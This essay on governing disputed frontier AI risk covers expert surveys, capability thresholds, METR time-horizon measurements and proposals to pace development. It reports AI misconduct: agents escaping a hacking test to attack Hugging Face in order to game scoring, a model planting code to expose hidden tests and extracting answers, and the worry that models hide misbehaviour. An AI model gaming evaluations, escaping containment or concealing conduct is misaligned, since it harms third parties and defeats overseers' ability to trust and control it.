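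This is weak support for his explanation. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in that belief. People who are already worried also have more reason to read about safety. Field's own experiment was a better test because he assigned short readings at random. Three were warnings about advanced technology and one was an ordinary news article. None clearly changed people's views, though the excerpts may have been too short to do so. The sample also included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship.

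In the same survey, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must therefore have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, because a danger can be exaggerated and still be worth some people's time.

### Eight weeks of argument

A 2022 forecasting tournament with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts exposed large disagreements about AI. The following year, Rosenberg and colleagues tested whether longer discussion would narrow them. They recruited 11 experts worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. For eight weeks the participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for "cruxes", the questions whose answers would change their minds most. These answers were usually due by 2030. The median sceptic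 spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant 31.

The worried group and the sceptics hardly converged. The worried group's median forecast fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. Many participants didn't attribute even these changes to the arguments they had heard. Misunderstanding probably didn't cause the disagreement, because each group could summarise the other's case well. One of the best cruxes was whether independent testers would find that an AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown, but the answer was expected to close only about 5 per cent of the gap between the groups' forecasts.

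The groups agreed much more about the distant future. Both thought it about 90 per cent likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The worried group put the chance of extinction or another very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years at 40 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 30 per cent. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans in 2045 as the main force shaping the future, while the sceptics expected this in 2450. The dispute was therefore largely about timing. The study included only 22 people, recruited because they disagreed, so it can't show how common either view is.

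### Sorting the disagreements

Rosenberg and colleagues name four main sources of disagreement, all about facts. The other three rows below come from elsewhere in their project and from the surveys.

| Disagreement | Kind | What might end it |
|---|---|---|
| When AI will far exceed human abilities | Missing knowledge | Measurement, and time |
| How often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction | Missing knowledge | Experiments on systems as they improve |
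| Whether killing everyone would remain difficult | Missing knowledge | Perhaps nothing, since nobody can test it |
| Whether society would respond in time | Missing knowledge | Experience with smaller accidents |
| How much an argument with many steps, or a test result, shows | Interpretative ambiguity | Agreement beforehand on what would count as evidence |
| Whether people who hand decisions to AI have lost anything | Interpretative ambiguity | A shared definition of the harm |
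| How much danger is worth running for the benefits | Normative ambiguity | A decision procedure that the losers accept |

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) likewise treats what current methods can achieve and how fast abilities would grow as central points of disagreement. It adds that forecasts affect the outcomes they predict. If a warning leads governments to act and nothing goes wrong, both those who gave it and those who dismissed it can claim to have been right, so even a factual dispute may remain unsettled as time passes.

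The fifth row is classed as interpretative because the parties read the same material differently. This classification is debatable, since their argument is ultimately about likelihood, which the 2005 definition leaves to uncertainty. Sceptics gave little weight to long theoretical arguments and assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived. METR (2025), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reports significant disagreement even about measurements of AI's ability to do AI research. Some experts expect this ability to transform the economy, while others doubt it. More measurements of the same kind may not help until both sides say in advance what they would infer from them.

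The evidence for the last row is weaker than it looks. AI Impacts asked researchers which global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years. A faster pace was chosen by 34 per cent, a slower one by 34 per cent and the current one by 29 per cent. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. But someone may want a slower pace only because she thinks the danger is greater, so these answers don't separate values from factual beliefs. To isolate values, a survey would have to ask everyone to assume the same odds, such as a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe and an even chance of curing most cancers by 2040. People might still disagree, for example if a man with cancer accepted that bargain and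 his neighbour objected that no company has the right to offer it on her behalf.

The sceptics' long time horizon raises another question of value, since a 30 per cent chance of disaster over a thousand years is a reason to act now only for people who care about their distant descendants.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped an isolated test of their hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies AI safety, investigated at OpenAI's invitation. According to the summary of the findings in SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 took part in the attack. The agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored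 so that they could game it.

People who accept all of this can still disagree about what it means. Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article mentions both gaps in OpenAI's testing procedures and coordination between hundreds of agents. An engineer who concentrates on the gaps sees a badly sealed test environment that needs improving. On that view, the risk is complex. The Los Angeles Times says the attack is partly what people worried about AI have long feared. For them, agents that broke into a company merely to get a better score confirm that an ordinary goal can lead to dangerous behaviour. A sceptic can answer that agents pursuing a test score are far from wanting to take over the world.

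This resembles the case of the two neurologists with the same brain scans, and it is the kind of demonstration that sceptics in 2023 had said would persuade them more than theory. Insider.gr adds that other developers soon disclosed similar incidents, which makes it harder to blame one careless company. The engineer's reading could still be right, since the whole industry may seal its test environments badly. It would be much harder to defend if similar attacks continued after developers had fixed those environments.

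Some experts became more worried in the following weeks. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes the researcher Paul Christiano as now seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". It is unclear how much the incident changed expert opinion in general, because the institute's survey and the AI Impacts survey both preceded it, and the survey that Sandle reports can't be compared directly with either.

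### How other papers classify AI

Papers on AI governance mostly use terms similar to IRGC's rather than its four risk classes. Of the examples Renn scores, the closest to frontier AI is information technology in "smart" cities, which would count as ambiguous under his rules.

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) describes AI as a complex system that governments have to regulate under "deep uncertainty". It recommends early action that governments can scale up, and rules that respond quickly to change. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) goes further and argues that complexity defeats risk-based regulation, because nobody can list the harms in advance and the rules themselves change how people and systems behave. Both papers treat complexity as the reason experts can't work out the risk, so AI would fall in IRGC's "uncertain" class rather than its "complex" one.

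*An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) reaches a similar result by separating measurable risks from "known unknowns" and "unknown unknowns". It questions whether anyone can calculate many of AI's harms. It also discusses the EU's AI Act, whose categories, from minimal to unacceptable, rank risks by severity regardless of how well anyone understands them.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) treats AI risk in a way that is closest to IRGC's complex class. It defines risk by likelihood and severity and applies methods from safety engineering, in which analysts describe a scenario, then estimate its likelihood and consequences. This could work well for cyber misuse. For loss of control, analysts could build the same kind of model, but they would have to use guesses that differ by a factor of more than 100.

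### Uncertain or ambiguous

The case for treating frontier AI mainly as uncertain is that its most serious dangers have no track record. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe, and that each estimate rests on theory and personal judgement. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped to develop modern AI, told the BBC that a 10 per cent chance of extinction within a decade was not unreasonable, but also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it" (quoted in *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, International Business Times, 2026). Few people dispute that extinction would be bad. On this view, the sensible response is precaution, because public debate cannot establish whether an AI will resist shutdown.

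The case for classing frontier AI risk as ambiguous starts with two groups that studied the same material for eight weeks and still disagreed widely. If the problem were only missing knowledge, they might have been expected to admit similar ignorance. Experts and the public also disagree about AI's benefits. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 57.5 per cent of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, against 42 per cent of the public. Deciding where precaution should stop also means choosing between people who want a new medicine soon and people who fear the model that might find it.

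The first case is stronger for biological weapons and for keeping AI systems under control, where the urgent questions are about what the systems can do. The second is stronger for work and power, and for the decision about whether to build more capable systems. Under Renn's ranking, a government that insisted on a single label would have to choose ambiguity. The scheme would then prescribe a public discussion without specifying what developers may release during it.

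## Capability thresholds as a way of handling disputed AI risk

Developers can already use capability thresholds to decide what they may release while people disagree about the danger. A capability threshold is a level of ability that, once an AI model reaches it, triggers stricter safeguards set out in advance. Anthropic calls this arrangement an if-then commitment.

People who disagree about the odds of a disaster can still agree on a rule that requires a safeguard once a model reaches a capability threshold. Suppose the safeguard would cost $100 million. A sceptic who sees a 1 per cent chance that any model will reach the threshold puts the expected cost at $1 million, a low price for insurance. A worried expert who sees a 60 per cent chance puts it at $60 million and thinks the protection is worth it. They may still disagree later about whether a model has reached the threshold.

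### From a scenario to a safeguard

The lower of the two weapons thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) shows the steps:

1. **Scenario.** Someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, makes and uses a chemical or biological weapon that could do catastrophic damage.
2. **Capability.** Few such people could do this alone, so a model would have to help them significantly.
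3. **Test.** The developer gives the model sets of questions, or compares novices who have the model with novices who don't.
4. **Trigger level.** Somebody decides how much help counts as significant. Anthropic gives no number.
5. **Safeguards.** Anthropic filters dangerous requests, exempts trusted users from some filters, pays outsiders who find ways round them, and protects the model against theft.

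OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of capability. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could open up unprecedented ones. OpenAI doesn't deploy a High model until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. But according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, OpenAI had not yet specified those safeguards.

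### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which set a limit on the probability and severity of harm. It notes that a model's capabilities are easier to evaluate than its risk, and that a risk threshold can help a developer decide where to set a capability threshold.

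In a hypothetical example, a government will accept one successful biological attack every 1,000 years. Twenty groups each attempt one attack a year, and without AI each attempt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, so one attack would succeed every 5,000 years on average. A model that made every group five times as likely to succeed would raise the rate to the government's limit, so the developer should set its capability threshold no higher than that. But if there are 100 groups, the rate is already at the limit without AI. Nobody knows the number of groups. A developer who sets a capability threshold without doing this calculation still relies on a guess about attackers, but can leave it unstated.

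The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which developers can choose to follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, combines the two kinds of threshold. It asks developers to write scenarios for each systemic risk, test the model, and estimate the probability and severity of harm. The estimate can be a figure or just a word such as "moderate". Developers also define measurable tiers based on capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. They add a safety margin in case the tests missed some of the model's abilities or people get round the safeguards. They may proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable.

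### What a threshold takes for granted

In risk governance terms, all this belongs to the risk-based strategy. A capability threshold, like the safety goal for the hospital's power supply, needs agreement on the scenario, the measure and the tolerable level.

Some scenarios have no threshold. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, and Fortune (2025) reported that the company would instead rely on terms of service that restrict political campaigning and on monitoring for misuse. People who worry more about AI propaganda than AI-designed pathogens may think OpenAI is measuring the wrong thing. OpenAI was also still developing scenarios and tests for several other dangers, including models that undermine their own safeguards.

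### One test with three results

People can disagree about the measure even when they all have the same data. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find its time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person (METR, 2026). The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it planted code in its intermediate submissions to expose the hidden tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

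METR calculated the horizon in three ways. The last two columns apply a hypothetical 100-hour trigger, first to METR's best estimate and then, more cautiously, to the upper end of its range.

| Treatment of cheating | Best estimate | 95% range | Best estimate over 100 hours? | Upper end over 100 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No | No |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | No | Yes |
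| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not reported | Yes | Yes |

Even the cautious rule gives different answers depending on how cheating is interpreted, so a safety margin doesn't settle what cheating means. An engineer who wants to know whether the model can do the job will count an exploit as a failure. A security analyst may reply that extracting hidden answers from a test environment is itself a worrying skill. They agree about what the model did, so their dispute is a case of interpretative ambiguity.

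METR considered none of its three figures robust. It still concluded that the model had not reached OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement, because other test scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. This was sensible, but METR was relying on expert judgement after the measurement had failed.

The model's misbehaviour was just as hard to interpret. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught the model cheating and concealing things, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch something worse. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since they could have learned to hide it. The argument is reasonable, but it means that a developer can't use a simple count of bad behaviour as a trigger, because a low count could mean either that the model is safe or that it hides its misbehaviour.

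### The line between two weapons levels

Anthropic's higher weapons threshold concerns new chemical and biological weapons whose consequences would be at least comparable to those of Covid-19. Until May 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the description focused on help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Under the new wording, a model reaches the threshold if it can replace the scarce experts who are now the main barrier, so that a well-funded team could design and deploy a weapon without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

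Suppose a project has ten stages, and a model does nine of them as well as a good scientist, but the tenth still needs a specialist. The model helps the team enormously, so it could well exceed the old threshold, but it falls short of the new one. Anthropic calls the change a clarification. If the tenth stage is what stops attackers, the new wording describes the danger better. But a biosecurity official who thinks a team with money can usually find a specialist would want the safeguards sooner.

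Anthropic recommends that developers guard against opportunistic theft of a model at the lower capability level and against well-resourced attackers at the higher one. The higher standard is probably close to the fourth of the five security levels defined by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. These recommendations are for the whole industry, and Anthropic itself promises less. For the higher level, it plans to extend its existing protections to more uses and to advise policymakers on the most worrying routes to a weapon.

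### Acting before there is proof

Defenders of thresholds can reply that a threshold doesn't require a probability estimate. A developer can apply the safeguards as soon as it can't show that a model is below the threshold. Used this way, the threshold is precautionary, because doubt about the measurement is enough to trigger the safeguards.

In August 2026, OpenAI acted on a capability threshold before it knew whether its model had reached it. Its Critical level for cyber attacks covers models that can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that the company "cannot rule out" this level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. Testing was still under way, but OpenAI tightened its security, paused internal work on Astra that did not meet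 the new requirements, and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent for risky actions. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) still described the evidence as preliminary.

In February 2026, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the company's threshold then in force for AI that speeds up AI research, but admitted that ruling out that it had required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

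By July, the threshold would be met if AI could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or if automated AI research had plausibly helped to double the pace of progress. Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a baseline in which computing power and efficiency each triple in a year, for a ninefold gain. At double the pace, a year would bring two years' worth of progress, or an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

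In a stock-market filing of 2 November 2026, Anthropic warned that it might soon meet this threshold, and on 10 November it declared the threshold met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it relied on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. On 9 November, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that this judgement is compatible with the declaration, which concerns where the research is heading rather than a single model.

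These cases answer much of the objection about measurement. They also show that developers can take precautions before experts settle their dispute about AI. But "cannot rule out" can be applied strictly or loosely. In June, METR was willing to rule out a Critical level although its main test had produced no reliable result. In August, OpenAI considered strong but incomplete results enough to act on. Both decisions are defensible, and the second concerned a different danger, but the standard doesn't specify how much doubt is too much.

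Developers also have to return to judgements of probability when they justify continuing. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic claims that severe, pervasive misalignment of an unknown kind, in which a model has goals its developers did not intend, is "very unlikely", and that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". One reader might take these phrases to mean a 1 per cent chance of misalignment and a 30 per cent chance that the defences fail, which gives a combined chance of 0.3 per cent. Another might take them to mean 10 and 45 per cent, which gives 4.5 per cent, or 15 times as much. Both readers could accept the wording but disagree about whether the developer should continue.

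### Who sets the level and who may object

Developers mostly set the thresholds themselves. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and how to respond. At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders recommends safeguards. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that developers also determine how much risk is acceptable under the EU code. The code requires them to fix their criteria in advance so that they can't adjust their tolerance just before a release.

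That protection is useful but limited, because developers can still rewrite their frameworks between releases. Anthropic reworded its threshold for AI research in April and July 2026 and its higher weapons threshold in May. It explained each change publicly and conceded that the research threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Revision can be reasonable, since IRGC also wants authorities to correct a classification as they learn, but a company proposing to revise its own thresholds has a commercial interest in the outcome.

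Anthropic's staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and at least 200 of them see the full risk reports. Anthropic requires outside review when a report covers models past the research threshold and leaves out important information. Outside reviewers may publish their disagreements, which can embarrass the company, but they can't stop a release. Zvi's October 2026 commentary *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* summarises METR's response to a risk report as questioning the method while affirming that the risk was low.

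METR had even less freedom in evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information. METR reports that it changed none of its conclusions after OpenAI's review, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

People outside these circles have hardly any role. Samwald and colleagues list community consultations and interviews with laypeople among the methods a developer can use to gather information. They also ask developers to say whether outsiders, including governments, influence the decision to proceed, but a developer could presumably answer no. This is roughly the level of participation that the risk management escalator assigns to complex risks, except that the company takes the agency's place.

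Anthropic itself thinks that third parties should ultimately judge whether a developer's safety case is good enough. In an essay published on 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for regulators who could block a model's training as well as its release (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). This would move the decision to a body that citizens can at least petition.

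### The weakening of promises to pause

A precautionary trigger protects people only if it leads to action. Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from March 2025, allowed the company to deploy a model only if the model was far enough below the thresholds or had the required safeguards. The policy required this regardless of what competitors did. Anthropic replaced the policy in February 2026 and now says it "cannot commit" to following its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

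Its reason is that total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. Suppose the careful company's models add 1 percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe, and a careless rival's models add 5. If the rival copies the careful company's safety research and this lowers the rival's share to 3, the total is 4 points while the careful company continues and 5 if it stops. If the research lowers the rival's share only to 4.5, the total is 5.5 points, and stopping is better. The argument therefore holds only if the research reduces the rival's risk by more than the careful company's own models add. Nobody can measure that reduction, and the company has an interest in overestimating it. Anthropic partly recognises this problem, and requires its board and a separate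 oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, to approve the risk report when such a comparison plays a major role in a decision to proceed.

Anthropic still promises to delay a model that passes the research threshold, if necessary, in two situations. One is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The other is when every competitor that has or will soon have one can make a strong case that it has contained the risk. If the race is close and even one competitor can't make that case, the promise doesn't apply, although the company says it would strongly consider pausing. Amodei says the leading American developers are often only a few months apart, so a clear lead may be rare.

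Fortune reported in 2025 that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with a critical risk if another laboratory had already released a similar one.

Anthropic still slowed down under its weaker promises. Mathur reports that Amodei announced in a November essay that training of the next model would start in January, at least six weeks late, to allow for better safeguards, and that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the same announcement as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. The delay is evidence that a developer may take costly precautions without a binding rule. But it gives competitors and worried citizens no assurance about later models, because Anthropic can choose differently for those.

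### The disputes that thresholds fit

Thresholds work best for cyber attacks and biological weapons, because hardly anyone defends these harms, and people who disagree about how probable they are can agree on which model capabilities would make them more likely. They still have to decide where to set the threshold, as the rewording of Anthropic's weapons threshold shows, but virologists and security specialists can debate that with evidence.

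A capability threshold for loss of control can keep safeguards in place while experts disagree, provided someone other than the developer can challenge the developer's interpretation of the tests. But it can't resolve the disagreement about what a model has demonstrated when it cheats on a test. Before the next test, METR and a developer could agree on how to score cheating and what to do if the answers still differed.

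Thresholds are very poorly suited to disputes about work and power. A developer could define a level at which a model can replace translators, but the translators and their employers would disagree about whether to prevent that. Anthropic cites rapid disruption of the global balance of power as a reason for its research threshold, but the safeguards it recommends are aimed at thieves, malicious insiders and models with dangerous goals. A company could therefore adopt all of them and still become more powerful than most governments.

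The same gap appeared when Anthropic declared that threshold met. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, and its chair, Max Tegmark, criticised the company for racing towards AI that can build itself, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). Better security and monitoring would not answer the objection that no company should be racing to build such AI.

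## Deliberation when AI capabilities change quickly

The public could debate whether any company should race to build such AI, but companies can keep building it during the debate. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly spent five months on abortion, and the referendum came 13 months later. A consensus conference lasts three or four days, but organisers usually need about half a year to prepare one. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI took just over nine months, from September 2024 to July 2025. Independent experts drafted it, and nearly 1,000 participants could comment.

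METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI model can complete half the time, gives a rough idea of how far AI advances in such a period. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) puts it at 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, though a later correction lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter version that requires 80 per cent success.

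If the horizon doubles every *d* months, a process that lasts *m* months ends when task length has grown by a factor of

2^(*m* ÷ *d*)

For a nine-month process and a doubling every four months, this is 2^2.25, or about 4.8.

| Process | Months | Growth if the horizon doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irish assembly, up to its recommendations | 5 | 2.4 times | 1.6 times |
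| Consensus conference, with preparation | 6 | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| EU Code of Practice | 9 | 4.8 times | 2.4 times |
| Irish assembly, up to the referendum | 18 | 23 times | 5.9 times |

In the Irish case, most of the time passed after the citizens' assembly had finished, so a faster parliament would have helped more than a faster assembly.

Nobody can be sure that the trend continued through 2026. METR says its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and the strongest models have reached that range.

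Danger also doesn't rise in proportion to the length of the tasks a model can complete. Suppose an attack on a power grid would take a skilled hacker 40 hours. A model whose horizon grows from 2 hours to 10 would still usually fail at it, while one whose horizon grows from 10 hours to 50 would succeed more often than not, unless its safeguards stopped it. Both have improved fivefold, but only the second has become a serious threat to the grid. The calculation shows that a panel's briefing papers will be out of date by the time the panel reports, but it gives little indication of how much the risk has grown.

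### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described a more general problem of timing in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation*, 2012). By the time the need is apparent, change has become slow and expensive. Croy (1996) retells Collingridge's example of the car in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. Once the pollution was obvious, too many other things depended on the car for change to be easy.

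Collingridge thought better forecasting would not solve this. He advised making decisions that are easy to correct, where people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and undo it at little cost. A company that offers an AI model only through its own servers can withdraw it within hours. If it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make the model work), anyone can keep a copy. The first decision is easier to correct, even if nobody can predict how people will use the model.

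Croy objects that this flexibility costs money, and that early on, nobody can estimate how much of it is worth paying for. A developer therefore needs some of the foresight that Collingridge says is impossible. Croy thinks most technologies fall between the two extremes, since people in 1990 could forecast the effects of electric cars much better than anyone in 1908 could forecast those of the first cars. He would settle for having some options under development that are easy to correct. That is sensible for most products, but it offers little protection if one of the other options could do irreparable damage.

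*Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that history refutes the most pessimistic version of the dilemma. Governments let millions of dirty cars onto the roads and then cleaned them up, which worked because the damage was gradual and mostly reversible. In the 1970s, biologists halted some experiments on recombinant DNA while they assessed the danger. They could do this because they were few, knew one another and depended on public funding. Frontier AI also has few developers, but they are commercial rivals and use private money. The article also lists AI among technologies so loosely defined that rules can easily miss their target.

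IRGC lists both deliberation cut short by time pressure and "paralysis by analysis" as failures, but gives no rule for deciding how long deliberation should last. Delay can also have causes other than consultation. IRGC reports that during Britain's epidemic of mad cow disease, concern for the industry's finances delayed a ban on dangerous cattle feed by five weeks.

### Rules with planned revisions

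One response is planned adaptive regulation. As IRGC describes it, regulators schedule reviews when they first write a rule, monitor how it works, and pay for research to inform the next version. IRGC says this combination is still rare.

The American limit on fine particles in the air, for example, has changed as evidence came in, but each change took more than a decade. The law requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its air-quality standards every five years. In 1997 the agency set an annual limit of 15 micrograms per cubic metre, and Congress then funded a research programme on the health effects. The agency lowered the limit to 12 in 2012 and to 9 in 2024.

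Anthropic has proposed something similar for AI, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. At least once a year, the government would review the criteria for which developers the rules cover. Developers would publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days. If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows eightfold between annual reviews, so annual reviews alone are probably too slow. A serious incident or a surprising test result could also trigger a review, much as a capability threshold triggers safeguards.

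Adaptive rules keep officials up to date, but they don't give the public a say unless someone builds that into the reviews.

### Standing panels and interim limits

A standing citizens' panel could take part in each review without months of recruitment. The German-speaking community of Belgium has had a permanent citizens' council since 2019. Its 24 members serve for 18 months, choose topics and convene larger assemblies selected by lot. A similar council for AI could learn the basics once and then meet within weeks of an incident. Demos Helsinki's *What is the Collingridge dilemma* recommends early and continuous collaboration with the people a technology affects.

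Members who serve long terms may start to think like the experts who brief them. If terms are short, each new group has to learn the subject again. Replacing a few members every few months would be a reasonable compromise, though whoever organises the briefings would still have a lot of influence.

Interim precautions can also gain time for deliberation. A government could forbid developers to publish the weights of their strongest models until a panel has reported, because publication is the hardest step to undo. This ban would not cover models that companies use internally to build better ones. An interim rule to address that danger would have to limit development itself.

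### Calls to slow down

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. The letter, reproduced in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says society may need "the option to buy time" but that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

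An earlier paper, *Coordinated Pausing*, proposed a scheme for a coordinated slowdown based on tests for dangerous capabilities. It cited a survey of 51 experts in which 93 per cent thought developers should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further than the letter in September and called for slower progress now. Its plan has three steps. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to employees', companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek a global arrangement. Anthropic committed to the first step. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but proposes legal speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

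His reasoning closely follows Collingridge's dilemma. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour, whereas current models can. He believes even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. But a slowdown is hard to arrange when it would be most useful, because AI companies now have much more revenue to lose and governments see AI as a contest.

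OpenAI and Anthropic have already paused some model training. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the Hugging Face incident had forced the company to pause model training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in training models for release and a longer hold on its largest planned run. In September, after further incidents, OpenAI paused training of its latest models again, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company stopped some higher-risk training for several weeks.

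These pauses gave engineers time to improve security, but a few weeks is too short for any of the processes in the table. A lasting slowdown would help more. If the horizon doubled every eight months instead of every four, it would grow by a factor of about 2.2 during a nine-month process instead of 4.8.

President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). That view assumes that each company can judge when to delay without competition affecting its judgement.

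The US government's position is less consistent than Trump's words suggest. Nolan reports that it had earlier delayed models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Some state politicians also disagree with Trump. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI laws wrote that coordinated pacing is probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk thinks research is unlikely to slow, but suggests that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. This could reduce misuse, but citizens would then have to discuss systems they had never seen.

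Amodei says that more time for public deliberation "is surely a good thing", but his three steps assign roles only to evaluators, companies and governments. An open letter from the Future of Life Institute, signed by more than 50,000 people, gives the public a much larger role. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, the letter calls for a ban on superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. The quoted text gives no method for measuring buy-in, and a poll and a citizens' assembly could give different answers.

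### What the public has discussed so far

Two exercises in 2025 asked people how AI products should behave, a narrower question than how fast companies should build them. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) surveyed about 1,000 people around the world and compared their preferences with the company's rules for its models. Participants mostly agreed with the rules, and OpenAI changed some of the ones they disagreed with. But because this was a survey, they didn't have to answer one another's arguments.

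Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a more demanding exercise with several technology companies. Several hundred people in the United States and India discussed AI agents in small online groups. They were more comfortable with agents for low-risk tasks than for medical or financial ones, and wanted protections such as being able to approve an action before an agent completed it. The companies can use these findings when they design products, but the participants had no power over any decision.

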